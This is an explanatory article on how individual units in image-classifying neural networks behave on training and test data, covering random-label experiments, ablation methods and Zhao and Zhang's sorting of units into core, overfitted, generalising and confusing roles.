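# The roles of individual units in deep networks on training and test data, and their relation to generalisation

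## What is a unit, and what does it mean for a network to generalise?

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat", by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer contains many small computing elements called units. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the rules that units follow, by adjusting thousands or millions of numbers inside the network until its outputs match a collection of examples with known answers. A network generalises if it also gives right answers on examples outside that collection, which it must do to be useful. Some networks do this well, while others reproduce the answers in their training examples but do little better than guess on new ones.

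Since about 2018, several research groups have studied whether networks that generalise differ from networks that memorise in what their individual units do, or only in how the units work together. Most of this research uses networks that classify images.

### Layers, units and activations

The simplest layer is a fully connected one, in which every unit receives every number that the previous layer puts out. The unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number (its bias), and passes the sum *z* through a fixed function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which despite its name is a function and not a unit in the sense used above:

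ReLU(*z*) = max(*z*, 0)

A positive sum passes through unchanged and a negative sum becomes zero. The result is the unit's activation. After training, the weights and biases are fixed, but activations still vary with the input.

Take a toy network with two inputs, one layer of four units, and two outputs, "cat" and "dog". The input is the pair of numbers 1 and 2. If unit 1 has weights 1 and 0.5 and a bias of 0, its sum is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and so is its activation. If unit 2 has weights −1 and 0 and a bias of 0.5, its sum is −0.5 and its activation is 0. Let units 3 and 4 have activations of 1 and 3. The output layer then computes one score per class from the four activations, again as a weighted sum:

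- cat: 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 0 − 1 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 3
- dog: 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2

The higher score wins, and the network answers "cat".

Networks for images mostly use convolutional layers. A unit in such a layer has a small grid of weights, its filter, which often covers just three by three pixels. The filter slides across the image, and at every position the unit computes the same weighted sum, bias and ReLU. The output is therefore a grid of numbers, the feature map, which records where in the image the filter's pattern occurs and how strongly. Zhao and Zhang (2021), in *Quantitative Effectiveness Assessment and Role Categorization of Individual Units*, write the feature map of a unit *U* as

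*F*(*x*, *y*, *U*) = σ(*I*(*x*, *y*) ∗ *U*(*m*, *n*) + *b*)

where *I* is the input, ∗ is the sliding operation (convolution), *b* is the bias and σ is the activation function, in their case ReLU. They study the last convolutional layer of VGG16, a well-known image network with sixteen layers of weights. That layer has 512 units, each with a feature map of 14 by 14, so a single photograph produces 100,352 numbers there.

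From here on, a unit is one neuron in a fully connected layer or one whole feature map in a convolutional layer. Lecture slides from UNC Charlotte instead treat every entry of a feature map as a neuron, which gives 290,400 neurons for a layer with 96 filters and maps of 55 by 55. Research on the roles of units generally counts each map as one unit, as *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) does, so the same layer has 96 units. Counting whole maps makes sense for studying those roles because all the entries in a map share one filter and so respond to the same pattern.

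### Training accuracy, test accuracy and the gap between them

Training starts from random weights. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent, takes a small batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that is high when the network's outputs are far from the right answers. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch, and a training run usually takes many epochs.

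To test whether a trained network generalises, researchers hold some examples back from training. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, has 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks. Researchers usually train the network on 50,000 of these, the training set, and hold back the other 10,000 as the test set.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the formal definition behind this practice. *L*<sub>S</sub>(*h*) is the share of the training sample *S* that a model *h* misclassifies, and *L*<sub>D</sub>(*h*) is the probability that it misclassifies a new example from the same source. The generalisation gap is the absolute difference between the two, |*L*<sub>D</sub>(*h*) − *L*<sub>S</sub>(*h*)|. Computing *L*<sub>D</sub> exactly would take an unlimited supply of examples, so researchers estimate it with the error on the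 test set. Since accuracy is one minus error, the gap in practice is training accuracy minus test accuracy.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a small version of Inception, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. It classified 100% of the training images correctly and 85.75% of the test images, a gap of 14.25 percentage points. A fully connected network with three layers of 512 units also classified all the training images correctly but only 52.39% of the test images, a gap of 47.61 points.

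A network can have a small gap and still perform badly. One that guesses at random on CIFAR-10 scores about 10% on both the training and test images, so its gap is roughly zero. The gap is useful for judging what a network has learned only when considered alongside its training accuracy.

Memorisation is fitting training examples in a way that does not carry over to new ones. A lookup table that stored every training image with its label would only memorise. A real network may both generalise and memorise, learning the general look of a frog from most frog pictures while fitting a few odd or mislabelled ones individually. Its accuracy does not show which images it memorised.

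### The random-label experiments

In 2016 Zhang and colleagues replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, with a random one, so one frog might be labelled a truck and the next a ship. This left no relation between images and labels for a network to learn. The networks still fitted the random labels perfectly or almost perfectly. With the same settings as before, training took longer by only a small constant factor, although the researchers had expected it to stall or at least slow down a great deal.

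The table gives their results without any of the usual measures against overfitting. ImageNet is much larger, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes.

| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | true | 100.0 | 85.75 | 14.25 |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | random | 100.0 | 9.78 | 90.22 |
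| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | true | 100.0 | 76.07 | 23.93 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | random | 99.82 | 9.86 | 89.96 |
| Fully connected, 3 × 512, CIFAR-10 | true | 100.0 | 52.39 | 47.61 |
| Fully connected, 3 × 512, CIFAR-10 | random | 100.0 | 10.48 | 89.52 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.53 | 59.80 | 39.73 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.20 | 0.11 | 95.09 |

The two small Inception networks have the same architecture and perfect training accuracy, but only one has learned anything that helps it classify new pictures of, say, frogs and trucks, so training accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish them.

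When the researchers replaced the images with random pixels, the networks still fitted the labels, and they started to do so sooner than with random labels on real photographs. The suggested reason is that two patches of noise differ more from each other than two photographs of frogs do, which makes it easier to give them unrelated labels.

The paper also includes a proof that a quite small network, with one layer of ReLU units and 2*n* + *d* weights, can fit any labels to *n* distinct examples of *d* numbers each. The construction reduces each example to a single number and sorts the examples by that number. It then assigns one unit to each example, with a threshold just below that example's number, so that the unit is inactive for all earlier examples and active for that example and all later ones.

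Suppose three examples sit at positions 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the desired outputs are 1, 0 and 1. On the first example only unit 1 is active, at 0.5, so an output weight of 2 gives the desired 1. On the second example unit 1 contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3, so unit 2, active at 0.5, needs a weight of −6 to bring the total to 0. On the third example the first two units contribute 5 − 9 = −4, so unit 3, active at 0.5, needs a weight of 10 to bring the total to 1. Each unit's output weight is chosen to correct the output for one example. This proves that such weights exist, but gradient descent may well find very different ones.

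The experiments caused a stir because they challenged the standard explanation of generalisation. Classical learning theory considers the whole class of functions that a network could end up computing. If the class is simple enough for the amount of data, then with high probability training error and true error are close for every function in it. With random labels on CIFAR-10 the true error has to be about 90%, so under such a guarantee the training error would also have to be high, but it was zero. The class is therefore not simple enough, and a guarantee that fails for random labels cannot explain the small gap on true labels, since the network and the training method are the same. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that this does not contradict any theorem, because the theory only gives conditions that guarantee good generalisation, and a network can generalise without meeting them.

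The usual precautions against overfitting did not account for the difference either. The small Inception network scored 89.05% on the test set with random cropping of the images and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and 85.75% with neither, so most of its ability to generalise did not depend on them. Inception V3 still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels with weight decay and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen activations during training. The small AlexNet, however, failed to fit random labels with weight decay. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) still found no satisfactory explanation of why the networks generalise, and Sterkenburg and colleagues argued in 2026 that the newer accounts, which appeal to a preference for simple solutions, also leave a gap in the explanation.

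A network can memorise random labels and still have some units that respond to real structure in images. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes experiments in which VGG16 networks trained first on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images and then on fresh images. The first round of training sometimes helped the second, because the networks had picked up properties of the images. Under other conditions it hurt, because the later layers had become too specialised.

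### Label corruption as a research tool

Random labels soon became a standard way to produce networks that differ in how well they generalise. Researchers randomise a chosen fraction of the training labels, a procedure known as label corruption. Because this changes only the labels, two networks can share their architecture, size, training method and images but have very different generalisation gaps. If researchers instead compared a small fully connected network with a large convolutional one, any difference between their units might come from the design.

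The fraction of corrupted labels can also be varied in small steps. Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1 on CIFAR-10, and the networks fitted the training labels perfectly at every level while test error rose steadily towards 90%. At intermediate fractions, a network has to fit the corrupted labels one by one but can still use the real pattern in the rest, so both kinds of learning take place in the same set of units.

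Papers randomise labels in slightly different ways. Zhang and colleagues gave each image, with probability *p*, a label drawn uniformly at random from all the classes. With ten classes, about one draw in ten gives the true label, so *p* = 0.5 makes about 45% of the labels wrong. Morcos and colleagues shuffled a fraction of the labels among the images, which keeps the number of images per class unchanged.

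Corrupting the labels makes the experiment less realistic. A network with corrupted labels can fit the data only by memorising, whereas a network with clean labels and a large generalisation gap developed that gap in some other way, so findings about the units of one may not apply to the other. To address this problem, Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks of identical design on unmodified CIFAR-10, varying only the random starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate (the size of each training step). For their ImageNet runs with corrupted labels, they also had to omit data augmentation, the common practice of adding altered copies of the training images, because the extra copies would have prevented memorisation.

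### Removing units

Accuracy describes a network as a whole. To learn what one unit contributes, researchers use ablation, which means fixing the unit's output at a constant, usually zero, without changing any weights, and then measuring performance again. For a convolutional unit, this means setting the entire feature map to zero. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, compare ablation with neuroscientists' studies of brain damage, which cannot be as precise.

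For example, the toy network's four units had activations of 2, 0, 1 and 3 on one picture, and its scores were 3 for "cat" and 2 for "dog". We assume the picture shows a cat.

| Ablated unit | Cat score | Dog score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 2 | cat |
| unit 1 | 2 | 1 | cat |
| unit 2 | 3 | 2 | cat |
| unit 3 | 4 | 1 | cat |
| unit 4 | 0 | 2 | dog |

Only removing unit 4 changes the answer. Unit 1 is active but adds equally to both scores, and unit 2 was already at zero. Removing unit 3 widens the lead of the right answer, so a unit can hinder the network on a given picture. It may still help on others, as unit 3 does by raising the score for "dog" when the picture shows one. Researchers therefore average over many images, and the result depends on which images they choose.

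Cumulative ablation removes units one after another, without putting any back, and tracks accuracy or loss at each step. For example, the toy network might correctly classify 90% of a set of pictures, half cats and half dogs. Removing unit 1 changes nothing. Removing only unit 2 might lower accuracy by 3 points, and removing only unit 3 by 5 points, because either can largely make up for the loss of the other in recognising dogs. With both gone, no remaining unit pushes the output towards "dog", so the network labels every picture "cat" and accuracy drops by 40 points to 50%, far more than the two separate drops combined. Removing the units in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 therefore gives accuracies of 90%, 87%, 50% and 50% after each step, while removing unit 4 first would immediately lower accuracy to about 50%.

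The order of removal affects the curve, so Morcos and colleagues average the results over several random orders. Zhao and Zhang instead rank the units by estimated importance and remove them in that order or in reverse. They also start from a layer with every unit set to zero and restore the units one by one.

A unit's measured importance also depends partly on the constant that replaces its output. Morcos and colleagues found that, in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, fixing units at their average activation did considerably more damage than fixing them at zero, even though the average would seem a milder substitute for a unit's normal output.

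Researchers can measure the effect of an ablation on the training set, the test set or both, and the two results may differ. A unit that helps to fit corrupted labels could raise accuracy on the training set while leaving accuracy on new images unchanged or even lowering it. Zhao and Zhang use such differences to sort units into four roles, as does *Role Taxonomy of Units in Deep Neural Networks* (2024).

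## How are units sorted into four roles using training and test data?

Yang Zhao and Hao Zhang of Tsinghua University have developed two procedures for sorting units into roles. They published the first in 2021 and presented a revised version of the paper, *Quantitative Performance Assessment of CNN Units via Topological Entropy Calculation*, at a leading machine-learning conference in 2022. The second is in *Role Taxonomy of Units in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2023 workshop paper they wrote with Xiuyuan Hu.

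Both procedures deal with one layer and one class of images at a time, for example the last convolutional layer and photographs of partridges. Both use cumulative ablation in reverse: the researchers restore a switched-off layer unit by unit, in order of estimated importance for the class, and track how well the network recognises the class in the training set and in the test set. A unit's role depends on where it helps:

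| | Helps on the test set | Does not help on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps on the training set** | core unit | overfitted unit |
| **Does not help on the training set** | generalising unit | confusing unit |

A core unit for partridges might respond to a plumage pattern that appears in both sets of photographs. An overfitted unit might respond to something incidental in the training photographs, such as a fence behind several of the birds. A confusing unit does nothing for partridges but may be a core unit for another class. Generalising units are the hardest to explain, because training uses only the training images and so doesn't directly favour units that help only on other images. Zhao and Zhang expect such units to be rare and regard them as a sign of a well-trained network.

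### Ranking units by feature entropy

The 2021 procedure ranks units by how consistently they respond to the images of a class. The idea comes from an earlier manuscript by Zhao and Zhang (2020), *A topological approach to exploring convolutional neural networks*, which describes a filter whose ten strongest responses to a picture of a cat lie close to the cat's two eyes. If those responses were scattered across the feature map, either the picture would not show a cat or the filter would be useless for recognising cats. A useful unit should therefore respond strongly to most images of the class, and in a similar pattern each time. Feature entropy measures how similar the patterns are, regardless of the strength of the responses.

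Zhao and Zhang first take one unit's feature map for one image and turn it into a graph, a set of points with lines between them. A 14 by 14 map gives 14 points, and the number in row *i* and column *j* becomes the strength of the line between point *i* and point *j*. They add the lines from strongest to weakest and check after each step whether the graph contains a hole. Roughly, a hole is a closed loop of at least four lines with no shortcut across it. Triangles do not count, because the method fills in any group of points in which every pair has a line.

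The birth point is the number of top entries at which the first hole appears:

*b*(*U*) = the smallest *v* for which β<sub>1</sub>(*v*) > 0

Here β<sub>1</sub>(*v*), the first Betti number, is the number of holes in the graph once it contains the *v* strongest entries of the map.

Suppose the four strongest entries of a map are at (1, 2), (4, 3), (2, 4) and (3, 1), in (row, column) order. Each entry connects the two points with those numbers, so the four entries form a square. Neither diagonal is present, so the square is a hole. Its birth point is 4, the lowest possible value.

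The birth point also depends on where in the map the responses occur. If the same four responses were one row lower, they would be at (2, 2), (5, 3), (3, 4) and (4, 1). The entry at (2, 2) would connect point 2 to itself, and the other three would form an open chain, so any hole would appear later. A unit that reliably detects partridges could therefore have varying birth points because the birds are in different parts of the photographs.

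A hole in the graph also does not correspond to a visible ring of strong responses in the feature map. Zhao and Zhang tried a more literal method, the cubical complex, which works directly on the grid of the map. Almost 95% of the images then had no birth point, especially for units in deeper layers, so they could not compute the entropy. The holes are thus largely a product of how the method converts a map into a graph. They can still be a useful signature of a pattern, but they are hard to relate to what is in the picture.

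The next step is to repeat the calculation over the images of the class, usually a sample of 100 from the training set. If *P*(*x*) is the share of birth points equal to *x*, the feature entropy of the unit for that class is

*H* = −Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *P*(*x*) log *P*(*x*)

The entropy is zero if every image gives the same birth point, and highest, at the logarithm of the number of images, if every image gives a different one. With four images and natural logarithms, the birth points 6, 6, 6 and 6 give an entropy of 0. The birth points 6, 6, 9 and 9 give 0.69, and 6, 7, 9 and 12 give 1.39. A low value indicates a consistent unit, although this is mistakenly reversed at one point in the introduction to the revised paper. In a trained VGG16 network, one unit that Zhao and Zhang examined had an entropy of 1.87, while units with random weights averaged 2.87.

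If units were judged by entropy alone, some that hardly respond would score well. When a unit's feature map is almost entirely zero, no hole appears and the image has no birth point. A unit that responded to only two of 100 partridges might give the same birth point both times, and its entropy would then be zero. Zhao and Zhang therefore also record the selective rate ε, the share of images that have a birth point. If ε is below 0.1, they replace the entropy with (1 − ε) log *N*, where *N* is the number of images. This value is close to the maximum entropy.

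To rank the units of a single network, the revised paper combines the two quantities into one measure of effectiveness:

*H* / ε

Lower values are better. A unit with an entropy of 1.5 scores 1.5 if it responds to every image and 3 if it responds to only half of them.

### Restoring units in rank order

Zhao and Zhang restored the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG16 in this order, starting with the most effective, and recorded both accuracy and loss. They ranked the units once, using 100 training images, and applied that ranking to both the training and test sets, so the training and test curves follow the same order of units.

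Each role corresponds to a zone of these curves. Core units come first, and restoring them improves performance on both the training and test sets. In a network that overfits, overfitted units come next, and they still improve training performance but worsen test performance. In a network that generalises well, the units after the core may instead be generalising units, which slightly reduce training performance and improve test performance. Confusing units usually come last and improve neither. Zhao and Zhang judge the boundaries from the shape of the curves and give no numerical cut-off.

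In one of their networks, accuracy on the class peaked after they had restored only 18 of the 512 units, and was then higher than in the complete network. This can happen because the curves measure accuracy on a single class, and most of the other units mainly help to recognise other classes. A network that labelled every picture "partridge" would get 100% of partridges right. In the revised paper, test accuracy on the class rose from 54% to 100% when Zhao and Zhang removed 96% of the units, starting with the least effective.

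Balanced accuracy guards against this problem by averaging the accuracy on images in the class and the accuracy on images outside it. A network that always answered "partridge" would score only 0.5. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, removing units class by class raised average balanced accuracy from 0.759 to 0.945 at the best point. The smaller set of units is better at telling one class from the rest, but it would do badly at the network's actual task, which is choosing among 1,000 classes.

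### A ten-unit example

A made-up layer of ten units shows how the ranking leads to a count of roles. The units are numbered by their rank on *H*/ε. Each row gives the loss after restoring that unit and all those above it.

| Unit restored | *H* | ε | *H*/ε | Training loss | Test loss | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | | | 2.30 | 2.30 | |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.70 | core |
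| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.30 | core |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 1.00 | core |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.50 | 0.40 | 1.10 | overfitted |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 1.25 | overfitted |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.50 | 0.25 | 1.05 | generalising |
| 7 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 3.00 | 0.30 | 1.20 | confusing |
| 8 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 3.60 | 0.35 | 1.30 | confusing |
| 9 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 5.00 | 0.40 | 1.35 | confusing |
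| 10 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 6.00 | 0.45 | 1.40 | confusing |

For this class, the layer's three core units (1 to 3) lower both the training loss and the test loss. Its two overfitted units (4 and 5) lower the training loss but raise the test loss. Its one generalising unit (6) raises the training loss but lowers the test loss. Its four confusing units (7 to 10) raise both.

A real layer is less orderly than the example. With 512 units, most single steps change the loss very little, and a unit that slightly lowers the test loss may fall between two that slightly raise it. Zhao and Zhang therefore look at whole stretches of the curve. The drawback is that a unit gets the role of its stretch, even if its own effect differs from that of its neighbours.

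### The retrieval-of-function test

The 2023 paper replaces feature entropy with a much simpler score, the L1 norm of a unit's feature map, which is the sum of the absolute values of all its entries:

‖*U*‖<sub>1</sub> = Σ<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> |*U*(*i*, *j*)|

After a ReLU no entry is negative, so this is the unit's total activation. The intuition is that only a small group of units responds strongly to any one class, and that the network recognises the class mostly through this group.

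The retrieval-of-function test measures the size of the group. The researchers switch off every unit in the layer, which removes the network's ability to recognise the class. They then switch the units back on in descending order of L1 norm and measure the cross-entropy loss after each one. For a single image, this loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the right class. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30 and 0.9 gives 0.11. The loss falls as the important units return, until the curve reaches a turning point at *n*<sub>0</sub> units. These first *n*<sub>0</sub> units are the group that restores the function.

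According to its abstract, *Role Taxonomy of Units in Deep Neural Networks* assigns the four types by units' functional preference on "separately the training set and testing set". This points to running the test once with training images and once with test images, which gives two groups of units. Calling them *A* for the training set and *B* for the test set, the natural rule is:

- core units are in both *A* and *B*
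- overfitted units are in *A* but not in *B*
- generalising units are in *B* but not in *A*
- confusing units are in neither

To apply this rule to the ten-unit layer, suppose that ranking its units by L1 norm gives different orders on the training and test images, and that the turning point is the point of lowest loss.

| Number of units restored | Unit added (training order) | Training loss | Unit added (test order) | Test loss |
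|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 2.30 | | 2.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.60 | 1 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.10 | 2 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.70 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.40 | 6 | **0.80** |
| 5 | 5 | **0.20** | 4 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.25 | 7 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.30 | 8 | 1.05 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.35 | 5 | 1.30 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.40 | 9 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 10 | 1.40 |

The training loss is lowest after five units, so *A* consists of units 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The test loss is lowest after four, so *B* consists of units 1, 2, 3 and 6. Units 1, 2 and 3 are in both groups and are core units, units 4 and 5 are overfitted, unit 6 is generalising, and the remaining four are confusing. The counts match those from the entropy procedure only because the example is built that way.

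For all four types to occur together under this rule, each set needs its own ranking as well as its own turning point. With a shared ranking, *A* and *B* would both start at the top of the same list, so the longer group would contain the shorter one. A network could then have overfitted units or generalising units for a class, but never both. In the example, suppose the researchers used the training order for both sets and the test loss was lowest after six units. *A* would be units 1 to 5 and *B* would be units 1 to 6, giving five core units, one generalising unit and no overfitted units. Units 4 and 5 would count as core units although each raises the test loss.

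The entropy procedure uses a single ranking but avoids this restriction, because it depends on whether each curve is rising or falling in a given stretch rather than on membership of two groups.

### Is the L1 norm a good substitute for feature entropy?

The L1 norm takes far less computation, but the 2021 work had criticised scores of this kind, mainly because they depend on scale. If someone halves the weights of a filter and doubles the weights that the next layer applies to its output, the unit's L1 norm halves even though the network can behave exactly as before. In ResNet34, another common image network, halving the filter weights reduced one unit's norm from 122.1 to 61.1, while its feature entropy stayed at 1.71. A high norm also doesn't show that a unit has learned anything. Units with random weights in the same network had an average norm of 678, more than five times that of the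 trained unit.

These problems are most serious when researchers compare units from different networks. Within one trained network, as Zhao and Zhang acknowledge, units usually work on similar scales, and the retrieval-of-function test ranks only units from the same layer. Their own comparison of scores suggests that the L1 norm does reasonably well in this setting. When they removed units class by class in the order given by each score, the best balanced accuracy they reached was:

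| Score used to rank units | Best balanced accuracy (average over 1,000 classes) |
|---|---|
| Feature entropy | 0.945 |
| L1 norm | 0.928 |
| Class selectivity | 0.917 |
| Average percentage of zeros | 0.873 |
| Neuron importance score propagation | 0.838 |
| Geometric median of filters | 0.789 |

Class selectivity is how much more strongly a unit responds to its preferred class than to other classes on average. The last three scores come from research on pruning, which permanently removes units to make a network smaller and faster.

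Class selectivity did slightly better than feature entropy in another of Zhao and Zhang's tests, in which they pruned half of the units in VGG16's convolutional layers and then briefly retrained the network. Accuracy fell by 0.38 percentage points with class selectivity, 0.42 with feature entropy and 1.03 with the L1 norm. The scores evidently pick out overlapping but different sets of important units, so sorting the same layer with different scores could give many of its units different roles.

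### How stable is the entropy ranking?

Zhao and Zhang tested whether the 2021 procedure's ranking of units changes with the sample of images. They drew 100 random sets of images from one class and ranked all 512 units separately on each set. They repeated the test with set sizes ranging from 50 to 500 images.

For each size, they counted how many of the 100 rankings placed a given unit in the top 20. They then took the ten units with the highest counts and computed

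agreement = (1/10) Σ<sub>*j*=1</sub><sup>10</sup> (*s*<sub>*j*</sub>/100) · *I*<sub>*j*</sub>

where *s*<sub>*j*</sub> is the number of rankings that put unit *j* in the top 20. *I*<sub>*j*</sub> is 1 if the unit is also in the top 15 of a ranking computed from 1,000 images, and 0 otherwise. If nine of the ten units appeared in every top 20 and in the reference top 15, while the tenth was missing from the reference, the agreement would be 90%.

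Agreement exceeded 90% once each set contained 100 images. By chance, a given unit would be in the top 20 of 512 only about 4% of the time. Overlap between the sets can explain little of this agreement, because two random samples of 100 from the class's roughly 1,300 training images would share only around ten. The curves were also almost the same whether Zhao and Zhang removed units in the order given by a single 100-image ranking, the average of 100 such rankings or the 1,000-image ranking.

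This is good evidence that 100 images are enough to find the most effective units. It is much weaker evidence that the roles are stable, because the agreement score covers only the top ten units in the ranking, nearly all of which would be core units anyway. The boundaries between roles are further down, and in one of the networks the core zone extended to the 60th unit. The revised paper reports that the distribution of entropy among the 512 units also changed little between samples of 100, 500 and 1,300 images, but a distribution can stay the same while individual units change places. A direct test would repeat the sorting on different samples and count how many units kept their role. Even a perfectly stable ranking might not order the units by causal importance.

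### Choices that affect the result

Zhao and Zhang study the last convolutional layer because its units are more specialised. This should make it easier to separate the units that matter for partridges from those that do not. In a trained VGG16, feature entropy falls from layer to layer and is lowest in the last one, while a network with random weights shows no clear fall. The selective rate is also much lower in the last layer than in the others, which means that many of its units respond to few images of a given class. In an earlier layer, where most units respond to most images, the same procedure could well give a different mix of roles.

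How the holes in the graph are summarised seems to matter less. Zhao and Zhang tried replacing the birth point with the largest number of holes at any step, and with the total over all steps. The entropy of their reference unit was 1.87 with the birth point, 1.89 with the largest number and 1.92 with the total. They kept the birth point because it can take hundreds of times less computation, as the calculation can stop at the first hole.

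The definition of the turning point can change the counts considerably, even for the same network. In the ten-unit example, suppose the researchers stopped as soon as the next unit would lower the loss by less than 0.25, instead of at the lowest loss. The training group would shrink to units 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the test group to units 1, 2 and 3. There would still be three core units, but only one overfitted unit, no generalising units and six confusing units. The number of generalising units is especially sensitive to such choices if there are few of them.

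A unit's role also depends on the class. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) found in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that removing a single unit can severely damage accuracy on particular classes while hardly affecting overall accuracy. One example is a unit that responds selectively to beds. A procedure that used all classes together could easily classify this unit as unimportant, while one that used only bedrooms might place it in the core.

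Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) show the same dependence in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They ranked the units in one layer of a scene classifier by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on ski resorts. When they removed the 492 units that mattered least for ski resorts, accuracy over all classes fell to 2.1%, where chance is 0.27%. Nearly all of those units would count as confusing if ski resorts were the only class under study, even though the network needs them as a group to classify other scenes.

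For pruning, Zhao and Zhang deal with this problem by averaging each unit's feature entropy over many classes. The pruned network became more accurate as they included more classes, with only a slight gain beyond 100. Roles are harder to average, because the same unit can be core for partridges and overfitted for frogs. Researchers can average the number of core units over many classes, but they cannot call a particular unit core without naming the class.

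## Does the mix of roles track how well a network generalises?

Zhao and Zhang report that the mix of roles does track generalisation. In their experiments, the networks that generalise badly have more overfitted units and fewer confusing ones than the networks that generalise well. Most of the detailed evidence comes from two experiments on VGG16s, one with four networks and one with six. Part of the link follows from the definitions of the roles.

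### Four networks and one kind of snake

The 2021 experiment used a single ImageNet class, the hognose snake. Zhao and Zhang compared a pretrained VGG16 with three others that differed in how well they generalised. In each network they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer on 100 training images of the snake and restored them in that order.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) | Effect of restoring the units |
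|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.58 | 0.46 | 12 | accuracy peaks after 18 units, then slowly declines |
| Model 1 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 34 | accuracy peaks after 60 units, but the first 20 bring most of the gain |
| Model 2 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 55 | after the core, training accuracy keeps rising while test accuracy falls sharply |
| Model 3 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 85 | same as Model 2 |

The paper labels the networks with numbers in its table of accuracies but with letters in its discussion, so the last column is based on the assumption that the numbers and letters follow the same order.

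The pretrained network had few core units, no overfitted units and many confusing units. Its accuracy on the snake rose from 0.58 to 0.92 when Zhao and Zhang removed 96% of the units, starting with the least effective. This left about 20 units. When they restored units instead, accuracy peaked at a similar number, 18. Model 1 had many overfitted units and a lower peak accuracy than the pretrained network, which Zhao and Zhang attribute to competition between overfitted and core units during training. In Models 2 and 3, the overfitted units reduced test accuracy the most.

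The accuracies in the table are probably for hognose snakes alone. The test set has 50 images of each class, so accuracy on one class must be a multiple of 0.02, and all four test figures are. A pretrained VGG16 also scored 0.70 in the later experiment, which tested it on 200 classes. If the table does cover only hognose snakes, the gaps show how well each network generalises to new pictures of this snake, which may differ from how well it generalises overall.

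Zhao and Zhang conclude that a network that generalises well has a few core units, as few overfitted units as possible and a considerable number of confusing units. Apart from the two counts of core units, the paper shows the sizes of the groups only as coloured zones on the curves. Readers can therefore compare the sizes by eye, but have no ratios to correlate with the generalisation gap.

They also suggest that the better networks trade a little training accuracy for better test accuracy, because training accuracy gradually falls as the last units are restored. A simpler explanation is that those units mostly help recognise other classes, so restoring them would lower accuracy on the snake's training images whether or not it helped with new ones.

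### From one class to 200

In *Analyzing and Quantifying Generalization in Convolutional Neural Networks*, the same researchers (Zhao and Zhang, 2021) call data from one class "heavily insufficient" for any solid conclusion about generalisation. They extended the sorting to 200 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with 100 training images and 50 test images for each.

Since a unit can have a different role for each class, they describe it by its role shares:

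share of role *R* for unit *n* = (number of classes for which unit *n* has role *R*) / (number of classes)

A unit that is core for 8 of the 200 classes, overfitted for 12 and confusing for 180 has a core share of 0.04, an overfitted share of 0.06 and a confusing share of 0.90. Averaging a share over all 512 units gives the proportion of the layer's units that have that role for a class, averaged over the classes. If every class had 18 core units, the average core share would be 18/512, or about 0.035, and the average unit would be core for about seven of the 200 classes.

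The six networks were a pretrained VGG16 and five more that Zhao and Zhang trained from scratch on the whole ImageNet training set.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.754 | 0.700 | 5.4 |
| Model A | 0.633 | 0.556 | 7.7 |
| Model B | 0.779 | 0.662 | 11.7 |
| Model C | 0.864 | 0.598 | 26.6 |
| Model D | 0.892 | 0.490 | 40.2 |
| Model E | 0.975 | 0.411 | 56.4 |

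In the pretrained network and Models A and B, most units had a small core share, a small overfitted share and a confusing share close to 1. In Models C, D and E, the average core share was larger, the overfitted share was clearly larger and the confusing share was much smaller. The shares also varied more from unit to unit. Generalising units were so rare that Zhao and Zhang left them out of the comparison.

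These changes are not fully independent. A unit's four shares add up to 1, and the generalising share is almost zero, so the confusing share must fall by about the combined rise in the core and overfitted shares.

The larger core share is the least expected result, since core units help on new images. Zhao and Zhang explain it by comparing the units to a group of agents with many tasks, which works best if each agent takes on only a few. A unit that is core for many classes would then be poorly specialised. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately, for example by forcing units to specialise and measuring the effect on the gap.

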